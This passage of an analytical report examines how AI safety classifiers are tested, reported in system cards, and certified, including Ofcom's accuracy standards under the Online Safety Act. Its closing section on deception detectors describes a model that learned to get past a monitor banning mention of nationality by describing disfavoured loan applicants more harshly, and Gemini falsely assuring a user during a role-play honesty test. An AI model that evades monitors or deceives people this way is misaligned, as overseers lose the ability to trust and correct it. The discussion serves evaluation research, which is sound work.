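|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 50 | 57 |
| Harmless examples | 50 | 43 |
| Detection rate | 96% | 97% |
| Precision | 78% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | about 27% | about 14% |

These detection rates are "relaxed", meaning that a harmful message counts as caught if any of the five classifiers flags it, even in the wrong category. That is the right measure for this decision because a flag in any category triggers a rewrite. The relaxed rate was at least 96% on every set, and Jörke and colleagues concluded that the filter met their goal of "catching nearly all harmful messages even at the cost of extra false positives". They didn't specify what rate counts as "nearly all", so a lower rate, such as 92%, might also have passed.

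The filter's developers also corrected the labels, and the corrections improved its measured performance. Reporting results under both sets of labels lets readers see how much the corrections matter. The detection rate, on which the decision mainly depended, barely changed, but the false alarm rate fell by about half. Readers concerned about needless rewrites therefore have to decide whose labels to trust.

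A test with 50 harmful examples can rule out a bad filter but can't establish that a filter is very good. A filter that catches 48 of 50 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 86% to 99%. If the coach wrote 100 harmful messages during a study, the filter might miss 4 of them, or 14. The results for single categories are even less certain, because each category has only ten harmful examples under the original labels. The filter caught nine of the ten on mental health, and one more miss would have lowered that rate from 90% to 80%. The test also can't show how often the coach writes something harmful, because people wrote the examples for the test.

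The researchers also tested the rewriting step. On the corrected test set, only 0.18% of the harmful messages still counted as harmful after rewriting, which amounts to a single message in one of ten runs. But the same classifiers judged the rewritten messages, so this test would miss any harm they can't recognise.

Jörke and colleagues wrote that the results gave them confidence to go ahead with a four-week field study of 54 participants, 26 of whom used the chatbot. The evidence seems adequate for a study of that size, with approval from a university ethics board and a call from the researchers after the first week. It would be weak support for a public launch, and the researchers say that the results show "meaningful risk reduction, not elimination" and that larger deployments may need more work. The false alarms also bothered at least one participant, who complained of being told to see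 a doctor after every mention of feeling unwell.

### Release decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing their tests and safeguards. If the model would be dangerous without safeguards, the case for releasing it depends on classifiers and other safeguards, so the system card has to support the release decision as well as report scores.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which also opens the model's system card, begins by stating that Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the level of cyber capability the company calls Critical. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions for this reason. Before the launch, OpenAI had also announced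 that only a group of testers would initially get Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities, and had promised to be open about the remaining risks.

The argument for release is therefore that stronger protections and restricted access make up for a dangerous capability. A safety case would add how much remaining risk OpenAI would accept and what finding would make it withdraw the model. A detection rate for Astra's classifiers can't justify the release unless readers know what rate the argument requires.

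OpenAI has kept revising the Astra card since its release on September 3. According to its change log, OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment tests on September 22. A week later, it added an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. An always-on agent can behave differently from a chatbot, so evidence about the original product may not cover it. Clymer and colleagues likewise describe a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification".

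Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) also presents safeguards together with capabilities. It summarizes Anthropic's system cards, describing what each model can do, how the company tested its safety and which safeguards the company deployed. The latest summary, dated October 2, covers Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper companion to Claude Opus 5.5.

An earlier Anthropic release shows why a classifier statistic needs an accompanying argument. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic said the model's cyber classifiers would trigger 85% less often. But Anthropic had also changed its policy to let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, a normal part of writing secure software, while still blocking the same search in compiled programs, which attackers use more. Much of the drop may come from the new policy, so the figure supports the claim that the classifiers will interrupt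 users less, but not that they are more accurate. To justify deployment, Anthropic also has to show that the newly permitted requests add little risk and that the classifiers still catch the requests it wants to block.

### Results with and without safeguards

Testing a chatbot only with its classifier running can't show how much of the safety comes from the classifier. Suppose a chatbot with classifier A gives harmful answers to 4 of 1,000 dangerous requests. Without A, it might give 40 harmful answers, which would mean that A stops 90% of them and that a failure of A would be serious. Or it might give 5, because the chatbot itself refuses nearly every dangerous request, which would mean that A adds very little.

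Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, propose that companies report test results both with and without safeguards. They found that most companies published only one of the two. Tests without safeguards show how much harm is possible if someone defeats or removes them, and tests with safeguards show whether they work.

They demonstrated the idea on four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used a multiple-choice test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge whose questions were mild enough not to trigger safety filters. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

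| Model | Correct answers on the knowledge test | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 have similar knowledge scores, and o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro have similar compliance scores. Only the two columns together show that o1 depends on its safeguards more than Gemini does. Bowen and colleagues suggested that o1 appeared safe to offer through a controlled service as long as nobody could steal the model, and that GPT-4o needed stronger protection. They used cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which they call arbitrary. The example shows how a pair of results can lead to a decision, but a real decision would need defensible cut-offs.

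Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a more recent example. When its classifiers detect cyber work, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over, so Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's cyber tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scores far higher on tests of skills such as exploit development. Fable 5's modest score shows that the classifiers respond to ordinary test tasks. Red-teaming is needed to find out whether they also respond to someone trying to avoid them.

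According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some companies' safety frameworks prescribe a set of safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous capability. Others require a new assessment of the overall risk after the safeguards are in place. Without that assessment, a company can satisfy its framework by installing a classifier without showing that the classifier is good enough.

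### Developers as judges of their own products

A developer that writes its own safety case sets the threshold, chooses the experts, hires the red team and decides when the evidence is sufficient. It also stands to lose money if it concludes that it can't release the product. A long argument gives the developer many opportunities to make choices that favour release, and readers may assume the argument is rigorous because it is long.

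A developer can reduce the conflict of interest internally, though it still employs everyone involved. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it. In Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical example, the developer pays testers well for defeating the safeguards and hires only testers who own no shares in the company.

The better reply is that outsiders can examine a written argument, and they have begun to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In a framework, a company only promises how it will decide, but critics have examined the decisions too. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* examines companies' safeguards against biological misuse.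 It concludes that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their classifier-based safeguards were robust, though not a full safety case, and that Google DeepMind had published almost no information.

A reviewer can also accept a decision but reject the reasoning behind it. In a review of Claude Opus 4.6, thezvi agreed that Anthropic was right to release the model under its third level of safety protections, but thought the company's process for making such decisions was "breaking down" and might lead to a wrong decision about a later model. Reviewers can make this kind of criticism only if a company publishes its reasoning along with its scores and decision.

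How much reviewers can check depends on what they are allowed to see. Jörke and colleagues released their code, prompts and test examples, so anyone can rerun the Bloom filter and dispute the seven corrected labels. A company that protects a dangerous model can't be as open, because a full account of its red-teaming would help people get past the classifiers. AISI accepts that developers may withhold commercially sensitive details from some reviewers. Bowen and colleagues want government institutes to test models without their safeguards, under strict security, so that somebody outside the company can verify its claims. Even then, the reviewers could only advise, and the company could release the model despite a damning review.

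## The view that an authorised body should certify against a published standard

A certification body can refuse a company a certificate, whereas outside reviewers can only advise it. If the law or a large customer requires the certificate, refusal keeps the product out of that market or contract. People who favour certification think it would also help deployers, because most of them can't run a good test themselves. A small UK forum can't lawfully build a test set of indecent images of children, for example, because possessing them is a crime. If 500 forums are considering classifier A, one competent assessment could serve all of them, and A's developer would answer one set of questions instead of 500.

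The other argument is that a public standard is fairer to the people affected by a classifier's errors, who largely had no say in choosing it, such as users whose innocent posts disappear. They can't see or object to a standard that a company sets in private, whereas a public one gives them a chance to object before it takes effect. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, answers objections from the National Crime Agency, children's charities, privacy campaigners, Google and X in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), its advice on standards for software that detects terrorism content and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA). A public process lets both sides argue about whether missed detections or false alarms are worse, and it makes clear who decided.

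### Testing and certification as separate acts

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Two international standards are most relevant here. The first, ISO/IEC 17025, requires testing laboratories to be competent and impartial, use valid methods and evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements. The laboratory produces a test report, which might state that A flagged 900 of 1,000 harmful items.

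ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products. The body takes an application, has the product evaluated against the standard, reviews the findings and decides whether to issue a certificate. It can send the testing to a laboratory that meets ISO/IEC 17025. Whoever makes the decision must not have carried out the evaluation, and the body must not have designed the product or advised its maker on it. Many schemes require the body to keep checking the product, because its performance can drift after certification. The body can suspend or withdraw a certificate.

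Separating measurement from certification makes mistakes easier to trace. If a classifier passes and then performs badly, the laboratory may have measured it wrongly, or the standard may have been too low. NIST's face recognition tests cover only measurement.

In ISO's terms, an accreditation body vouches for laboratories and certifiers, and certifiers vouch for products. But UK law applies the word "accredited" to the detection technology itself, so what Ofcom calls accreditation is closer to what ISO calls product certification.

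### The decision rule

A laboratory or certifier that declares a pass needs a decision rule, which specifies how to account for measurement uncertainty when comparing a score with the limit. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to document the rule they use when they declare that something meets a specification.

Suppose that a standard requires a detection rate of at least 89%. Classifier A caught 900 of 1,000 harmful items, and an invented rival, B, caught 880. At 95% confidence in one direction, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points for A and 1.7 for B. The certifier could use any of three rules:

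| Decision rule | A (scored 90%) | B (scored 88%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass if the score is at least 89% | Pass | Fail |
| Pass only if the score minus the margin is at least 89% | Fail (88.4%) | Fail (86.3%) |
| Fail only if the score plus the margin is below 89% | Pass (91.6%) | Pass (89.7%) |

The first rule ignores the margin, so a classifier with a true detection rate of 88% would pass about 18% of the time by luck in which items were in the test. The second rule reduces that chance to less than 1%, but it would also fail a classifier with a true rate of 90% about 72% of the time. The third rule resolves uncertainty in the developer's favour.

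The choice of rule matters less when the test is larger. If A had scored 90% on 10,000 harmful items, its margin would be about 0.5 points and it would pass under all three rules. But the margin covers only sampling error. It doesn't cover errors from wrong labels or from test items that differ from live traffic, and a larger test doesn't reduce those.

The people who write the standard should choose the rule for turning a score into a verdict, because the choice depends on whether certifying a bad classifier is worse than rejecting a good one. If they leave the rule out, two laboratories could test the same classifier, get the same score and reach opposite verdicts.

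### The Online Safety Act and Ofcom's standards

The UK has built a certification scheme for technology that detects terrorism or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can issue a Technology Notice requiring a social network, messaging service or search engine to use accredited technology against such content. On services where users share content, a notice about CSEA can cover private messages as well as public posts, but one about terrorism can cover only public posts. Ofcom can also require a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or obtain technology against CSEA that meets the same standards as accredited technology.

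Section 125 of the Act, *Notices under section 121(1)*, defines accredited technology as technology that Ofcom, or someone Ofcom appoints, has accredited as meeting minimum standards of accuracy. The Secretary of State approves and publishes those standards after taking Ofcom's advice. Ofcom says the Act includes this requirement to protect users by reducing the risk that software wrongly flags legal content. That is a strong reason for a public standard, since a notice can force a company to scan its users' posts. Ofcom knows of no other regulator that has tried to accredit such technology.

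Ofcom's *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024) proposed an audit in which developers would submit evidence about their technology and an assessor would grade it. The consultation, which ran from 16 December 2024 to 10 March 2025, also asked whether to add independent performance testing as a second stage. In that stage, technologies of the same type would take the same test, and Ofcom would set the pass marks relative to the applicants' performance. The best available products would pass, and the pass marks would change as new products arrived. A product's result would therefore have depended partly on its rivals, and the best product in a weak field could have passed without being very good.

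On 8 May 2026, Ofcom advised the Secretary of State to adopt the audit without the independent testing. Its reasons included the cost to itself and to developers, and a concern that testing would deter applicants. The government published the *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. The details below come from Ofcom's May draft, which the Secretary of State could change, so developers should check the pass marks against the September text before they apply.

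### How the audit scores a technology

Ofcom's draft divides accuracy into four principles with 16 objectives between them. Technical performance covers test results and the quality of the data behind them. Fairness covers bias and whether people can understand the technology's decisions. Robustness covers security, reliability and resistance to attack, and maintainability covers monitoring and updates.

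For each objective, the developer answers a set of questions and supplies evidence. The assessor gives 5 points for evidence that is "robust and comprehensive", 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and none for evidence that is missing, inadequate or apparently misleading. The points for an objective are divided by the maximum and converted to a score out of 100. To pass, a technology needs:

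- at least 80 for the objective on performance metrics
- at least 40 for each of the other 15 objectives
- at least 60 for each principle, counting all its questions together
- at least 60 overall, with weights of 30% for each of the first three principles and 10% for maintainability.

The overall mark can't change any result, because a technology that scores at least 60 on every principle must have a weighted average of at least 60, whatever the weights.

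The example below shows how the first principle might apply to classifier A. The grades and the numbers of questions are invented, because Ofcom sets the questions separately from the standards.

| Technical performance | Grades | Points | Score | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance metrics | 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 21 of 25 | 84 | 80 |
| Dataset quality | 5, 1, 1 | 7 of 15 | 47 | 40 |
| Reproducible performance | 5, 1, 1 | 7 of 15 | 47 | 40 |
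| Secondary validation | 5, 1, 1 | 7 of 15 | 47 | 40 |
| Whole principle | | 42 of 70 | 60 | 60 |

A passes with no margin. If the assessor had marked any one of the 5s as a 1, A would have had 38 points, a score of 54, and would have failed. Two reasonable assessors could disagree about whether evidence is comprehensive or has notable limitations, but the draft's scoring framework sets exact pass marks and has no decision rule for uncertainty in the grades. The scheme does reject evidence that is weak throughout, since an applicant who gets 1 point for every answer scores only 20.

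The draft sets numerical limits for the audit scores but no maximum false alarm rate or minimum detection rate. Developers must evaluate the false alarm rate, show that the technology can detect the content, and use the results to decide whether it suits the settings they designed it for. Under the scoring, a classifier with a 0.1% false alarm rate and one with a 2% rate could both get full marks if their developers tested and documented them equally well. The audit focuses much more on whether developers have good grounds for their accuracy claims than on whether the technology is accurate enough.

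Ofcom's first sample question is about overall performance. A developer would get 1 point for in-house results on limited or uniform data, and 5 for independently verified results with large and varied test sets and a breakdown of false alarms by type of content and language. Another question is about how performance holds up over time. Studies shorter than six months earn 1 point, and Ofcom would prefer studies longer than a year. There are five sample questions on performance metrics, so a developer could get zero for one and 5 for the rest and still reach 80, even if the zero were for the first question, about measured performance. Ofcom could prevent this when it writes the final questions.

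The draft also makes allowances for developers who never had access to the data used to build or test their technology, as can happen with illegal images. If such a developer has a valid reason for providing no evidence on an objective marked with an asterisk, the assessor leaves that objective out of the calculation. Two of the three fairness objectives, on bias and on data processing, have asterisks. A technology could therefore pass on fairness solely because Ofcom and the technology's likely users can understand how it makes decisions.

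### From accreditation to a Technology Notice

According to Ofcom, accreditation determines only whether a technology "could be considered for requirement through a Technology Notice", not whether anyone has to use it. Ofcom also says that accreditation is not an approval or endorsement of the product.

Before sending a notice, Ofcom must find that the notice is necessary and proportionate for the particular service. The Act requires Ofcom to consider the kind of service, who uses it, how common the illegal content is, how much harm that content could do and what the company already does to remove it. For a notice that requires accredited technology, Ofcom must also consider the effects on free expression, privacy and journalism, and whether a less intrusive measure would significantly reduce the amount of illegal content.

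Ofcom has to appoint a specialist, whom the Act calls a skilled person, to report on whether to give a notice and what the notice might require. Ofcom must also send the company a Warning Notice and give it a chance to respond. Any notice it then gives can last up to 36 months, and the company can appeal.

Suppose Ofcom accredits classifier A for terrorism content. It might issue a notice requiring a large video site to use A, where such content is common and the existing filters miss most of it. It would struggle to justify the same notice for a gardening forum where such posts almost never appear. Ofcom says that a notice to one service would not automatically justify a notice to another, even if the two raise very similar concerns. It also thinks a notice is unlikely where a company's own technology already works well enough.

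The two stages partly answer the objection that an evaluator can't know the deployer's circumstances. The assessor judges the technology without knowing where anyone will use it, and Ofcom looks at the service later. But Ofcom makes that later decision, and the company that has to run the technology can only argue against it. A company that chooses an accredited product voluntarily gets no second stage and has to work out for itself whether the product suits its service.

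### Respondents' objections and Ofcom's answers

The National Crime Agency suggested that testing every technology on the same data, including real abuse images, could build trust in the results. It also wanted test sets to have a stated ratio of harmless to illegal content. For hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, the company Videntifier wanted developers to report results on named industry databases. Ofcom replied that even if it required particular databases in the audit, it would have no straightforward way to know whether developers had run the tests honestly.

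That reply is a weak defence of the audit, because developers can just as easily manipulate tests on data they choose themselves. Independent testing would have dealt with the problem, at a cost. The audit gives credit for independent verification, but different verifiers may use different data, so a buyer can't tell from two accreditations which product is more accurate.

Other respondents objected to judging a technology apart from the service that would use it. X wanted technologies evaluated continuously, including on X itself, and the National Crime Agency suggested assessing a company's whole moderation process, since several tools may work together. Ofcom answered that it can't know during accreditation which service will use a technology. Before it issues a notice, it will consider whether to have the technology independently tested for compatibility with the service. This order is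 sensible, but Ofcom has promised only to consider the test.

Privacy and civil liberties groups, including Big Brother Watch and the Internet Society, asked for a human rights impact assessment as part of accreditation. X argued that Ofcom shouldn't accredit technology for end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and recipient can read a message, because scanning for particular content would compromise the encryption. Ofcom agreed that a rights assessment is necessary but wants to do it when it considers issuing a notice. It declined to rule out any type of technology in advance, because the Act doesn't rule any out. As Ofcom argues, the effect on rights depends heavily on the service. But if a technology would break encryption wherever a company used it, Ofcom could learn that during accreditation and would gain little by waiting.

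The children's charity NSPCC and the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child abuse images online, wanted accreditation to become a publicly recognised certificate. The Foundation compared it to the Kitemark, a safety mark from the British standards body BSI. Such a mark would come closest to helping the small forum that can't test for itself. Ofcom said that accreditation "is not designed to function like the BSI Kitemark certificate". That is consistent with the draft standards, which would give the forum a reason to trust the developer's methods but would not give it an expected error rate.

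Several developers and trade groups worried about cost, especially for small firms, and one respondent feared that a few accredited suppliers could dominate the market and raise prices. Ofcom replied that accreditation is voluntary, that it had dropped independent testing partly to save money, and that developers can reuse evidence they already have. If several accredited technologies might suit a service, Ofcom will let the company choose between them where appropriate.

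Ofcom accepts that it may accredit nothing, in which case it could not require any company to use accredited technology. If no technology could meet the standards, Ofcom thinks the reason would probably be that no applicant had a sufficiently accurate product. The audit alone can't support that conclusion, because an accurate product with poor documentation would also fail.

Cyacomb, which makes detection technology, asked whether Ofcom could accredit hash matching in general instead of each product that uses it. Ofcom refused because accrediting the method would not show that a particular developer had checked its product's accuracy. Cyacomb also asked which changes to a product would end its accreditation, and Ofcom deferred that question until it sets up the scheme. The answer matters a great deal for machine learning products because an update can change their error rates. A certificate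 that covered every later version would apply to software that nobody had assessed.

### Accreditations and notices so far

Ofcom could not require any company to use accredited technology before the government published the standards on 4 September 2026, because no technology could be accredited until then. Accreditation within the first month would have been very quick, because in May Ofcom had not yet decided whether to assess technologies itself or appoint someone else, and it still had to write the final questions and application form. Google wanted any outside assessor to prove that it had no links to developers of detection technology and could keep their methods confidential, and Ofcom agreed that such factors were relevant.

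A notice would take longer, since Ofcom would first need the skilled person's report and the company's response to a warning. Ofcom had therefore probably not accredited any technology or issued any notice by early October 2026. The Act requires Ofcom to report every year on its use of these powers. Ofcom's *Annual Report on Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2025) reached Parliament on 26 February 2026, so a report on the scheme's first months will probably follow in early 2027.

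## The view that benchmark scores do not yet support even the capability claim

Sceptics doubt that a score on 2,000 labelled items measures classifier A's ability to detect harm. Their doubt applies equally to a certificate, a recommendation to use A and a plain report of its error rates, since all three would depend on those items. Classifier A flagged 900 of the 1,000 items labelled harmful. To conclude from this that A can detect harm, a reader must assume that the labelling policy captures what is harmful, that the labellers applied it correctly, and that the items represent harmful content in general. If any of these assumptions is false, the 90% may only show how often A agrees with one organisation's content rules. Testing A on 100,000 items with the same faults wouldn't help, because it would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely.

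An evaluator who says nothing about deployment can therefore still claim too much. Calling the 2,000 items a test of "harm detection" is a claim that needs its own evidence.

### Whether benchmarks match their names

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticised researchers' use of benchmarks as tests of general abilities such as "visual understanding". They argued that a finite dataset always reflects its makers' choices, so a high score on it can't establish a general ability. They compared such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street storybook that claims to show everything in the world but has an arbitrary set of rooms. GLUE's creators, for example, chose the tasks for this set of language tests from 30 proposals by colleagues, mainly by practical criteria such as licensing. In the 2011 version of the image collection ImageNet,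 45% of the pictures came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

"Harmful content" is as open-ended as "visual understanding", and an evaluator who collects whatever harmful prompts are easy to download repeats GLUE's mistake. But tests of safety classifiers usually come with a list of harm categories, which makes them narrower than GLUE. The objection applies mainly when an evaluator uses results on those categories to make claims about harm in general.

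To find out how common such weaknesses are, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences. Their main counts were:

- 78.2% of the articles defined what the benchmark was for, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned ideas with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness.
- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure.
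- 16.0% estimated uncertainty or used statistical tests to compare results.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

The first pair of figures implies that only about 41% of the articles gave a widely accepted definition. The counts are uncertain because reviewers who coded the same 46 articles had an average agreement of only 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers language model benchmarks in general rather than tests of classifiers. A benchmark can be valid even if its creators never explained why, so the review shows that evidence of validity is often missing, but not that most scores are wrong.

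Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for that evidence by comparing benchmarks. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators claimed to measure. Two tests of the same ability should rank the models in much the same order, but rankings on safety benchmarks in the same group often correlated only weakly. The safety group closest to a safety classifier's job was "safety detection", although the models tested were general-purpose. A weak correlation may mean that a test is invalid, or that its creators had a different but reasonable idea of safety. In both cases, readers can learn little from a benchmark's name about what a good score means.

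The problem also affects certification. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that benchmarks are meant to inform the EU AI Act's accuracy requirements for high-risk systems. They reviewed about 110 studies and list problems with construct validity among the systemic flaws of current practice. Because they searched for papers that criticise benchmarks, the number of studies shows how widely researchers share the concern rather than how many benchmarks are flawed.

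### Policies that define harm differently

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 freely available guards on 79,331 items. Detection rates ranged from 84.0% for Qwen Guard, a small version of Qwen3Guard, to 15.8% for MetaHateBERT, a hate speech detector. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75% of the harmful items. Harsh and colleagues conclude that many widely used guards flag dangerously little content.

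Some of that range comes from different operating points. Qwen Guard also flagged about 46% of the harmless items, compared with 7% for gpt-oss-safeguard, as calculated from the published figures. Ranking the guards by detection rate alone favors those that flag more items overall.

A guard's score also depends partly on how researchers translate its labels into "harmful" and "harmless". The researchers counted Qwen Guard's "controversial" label as harmful. If they had counted it as harmless, its detection rate would have been 46.8% instead of 84.0%, and it would have ranked tenth instead of first. Its precision would have risen from 68.8% to 89.1%, the highest in the comparison. They also included a politeness classifier and counted "impolite" as harmful.

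A guard's score also depends on which categories the test includes. The researchers themselves divided "safety" in a NIST risk framework into the test's eight categories. These include profanity but exclude terrorism, weapons and cybercrime, which the researchers classed as security. A guard whose developer cared mostly about weapons and tolerated swearing would do badly on this test even if it worked as intended.

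Most of the labels came from another classifier. About 85% of the items, including every harmless one, are from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. The researchers labelled these items harmful if Perspective API, the toxicity classifier from the model card example, scored them above 0.5 for any of seven kinds of toxicity. Most of the other harmful items came from BeaverTails, whose labels came from people. The table compares detection rates on the two sources.

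| Guard | RealToxicityPrompts (Perspective's labels) | BeaverTails (human labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 80.1% | 94.8% |
| EthicalEye | 71.5% | 30.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 22.0% | 63.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20.2% | 36.3% |
| MetaHateBERT | 17.9% | 10.2% |

EthicalEye ranks third of the 14 guards on RealToxicityPrompts and thirteenth on BeaverTails. The RealToxicityPrompts labels come from Perspective, which is also a toxicity detector, so EthicalEye may rank high there because the two agree about rude language. But the benchmarks differ in their items as well as their labels, so we can't tell from these ranks how much of the difference comes from each.

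Many of Perspective's labels also depend on scores close to the cut-off. The published counts imply that about 56% of the RealToxicityPrompts items scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 would relabel 17,994 items from harmful to harmless. Harsh and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7 and report that the ranking by detection rate stayed stable. By F1, however, Qwen Guard drops from first place at 0.3 to tenth at 0.7, partly because the share of items labelled harmful falls from 91% to 24%, which penalises a guard that flags many items.

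Differences in policy and labelling therefore explain much about the middle of the ranking and determine which guard comes first, but they don't explain the whole range. Without Qwen Guard, detection rates would still run from 77.3% to 15.8%, and MetaHateBERT caught only 20.2% of the items in the hate speech category, its speciality. Measuring precisely how much these differences affect the results would require testing all 14 guards again under a second policy.

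In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to make the policy explicit. They object that organisations invent their own harm categories, so they collected more than 150 published policies and extracted over 1,000 rules in eight domains, including finance, law and social media. Language models then wrote examples that broke each rule and harmless examples on the same topic. The labels therefore depend on how well those models followed their instructions, but readers can trace an item to a rule.

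The scores of the 19 guards tested varied widely by domain. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 83.5% on cybersecurity, 58.5% on finance and 6.0% on rules from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored 20.7% on streaming services and 0.0% on finance. The 3-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite Guardian varied much less, scoring between 63.8% and 90.4%. A score of 6.0% is good evidence that Llama Guard 4 won't enforce data protection rules, but not that it fails at the job Meta designed it for. An average across domains would hide this distinction.

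### Labels that people and software dispute

Agreeing on a policy doesn't guarantee correct labels. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, needed to label 82,880 computer-generated images as safe or unsafe, too many to do by hand. To choose a classifier, they had two people label 400 images, settle disagreements by discussion, and compare the resulting labels with those from three automatic classifiers.

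| Checker | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|
| SD Safety Checker | 59.0% |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 73.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 89.2% |

Suppose an evaluator had used the best of these checkers to label classifier A's test items, 10.8% of the labels were wrong, and A agreed with 94.5% of all the labels. A's true accuracy could be anywhere from 83.7% (89.2% − 5.5%), if all its disagreements fell on correct labels, to 94.7% (89.2% + 5.5%), if they all fell on wrong ones. A perfect classifier would agree with only 89.2% of the labels, so it would score lower than A. If the labels had come from the SD Safety Checker and A still agreed with 94.5% of them, its true accuracy would be between 53.5% and 64.5%.

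This calculation treats the human labels as correct, but the two people didn't always agree. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.786. If half of the images were unsafe, the two would have agreed on about 89% of the images before their discussion, so the best checker agreed with their final verdicts about as often as they had agreed with each other. Where the checker and the final verdict differed, it may be unclear which was wrong. In the Bloom study, correcting 7 of 100 labels cut the filter's false alarm rate by about half.

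The choice of checker also affected what Leng and colleagues could conclude. They compared older diffusion image generators with newer ones built on language models. With OpenAI's service as the checker, all five newer generators produced a larger share of unsafe images than both older ones on a set of long prompts. With Unsafe Diffusion as the checker, 31.3% of the images from the newer generator Janus were unsafe, compared with 38.3% and 33.7% for the older two. The broad finding that newer generators are less safe held with both checkers, but Janus was less safe than the older two only when OpenAI's service was the checker.

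Even correct labels can support the wrong conclusion. In a sample of complex unsafe prompts, 80% of the images from one older generator were garbled, and OpenAI's service rated nearly all of them safe. So a low unsafe score partly reflected the generator's failure to understand the prompt.

### Targets that resist labelling

Reviewers can usually tell by looking whether a picture shows violence. Deception is harder to identify because it depends on what the deceiver believes and wants. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider detectors for strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Some proposed detectors would examine a model's internal activity instead of its words, but testing them still requires examples of deception and honesty. Smith and colleagues give three reasons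 for thinking that researchers don't yet have examples they can label with enough confidence.

Misleading behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to avoid the penalty by describing the disfavoured applicants more critically. We can't tell from the text alone whether it planned to fool the monitor or picked up a habit of harsher wording.

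The model may also be role-playing. MASK, a test of honesty, includes a scenario in which the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the US president asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as a novelist might. MASK would label the answer dishonest, although the model may have treated the prompt as a request for fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who would probably write prompts like those in MASK, it very often named an AI safety researcher.

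Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes, in whatever sense a model has beliefs. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. A labeller who knows the truth would call Gemini's claim to be Qwen a lie, but the claim was honest if the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity.

Wrong labels of this kind could hide a serious weakness. Suppose classifier A were a deception detector and 800 of its 1,000 "deceptive" test items were role-play. It could catch all 800 but only 100 of the 200 cases of strategic deception. Its detection rate would still be 90%, but it would miss half the cases it was built to find.

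Researchers have proposed several ways around the problem. One is to look for any statement the model believes to be false, but this still requires establishing what the model believes. Another is to take labels from the model's written reasoning, which Smith and colleagues consider sound for current models. These labels would allow tests of detectors for deception that a model plans in writing, but they would mark all unwritten deception as harmless. Experiments that vary the situation and observe how the model responds could settle some of the remaining cases, but they would take much more work per item than reading a transcript.

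### What a narrower claim can and cannot say

Most of these objections are weak against a narrower claim. Suppose the evaluator reports that A flagged 900 of 1,000 messages that two trained reviewers had labelled as threats under version 3 of a forum's policy. That remains true even if another forum defines threats differently or nobody can define harm in general. Raji and colleagues support benchmarks for "concrete, well-scoped and contextualized tasks". Similarly, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a generally valid test of performance on such problems, but want more clarity when people use it to test logical reasoning.

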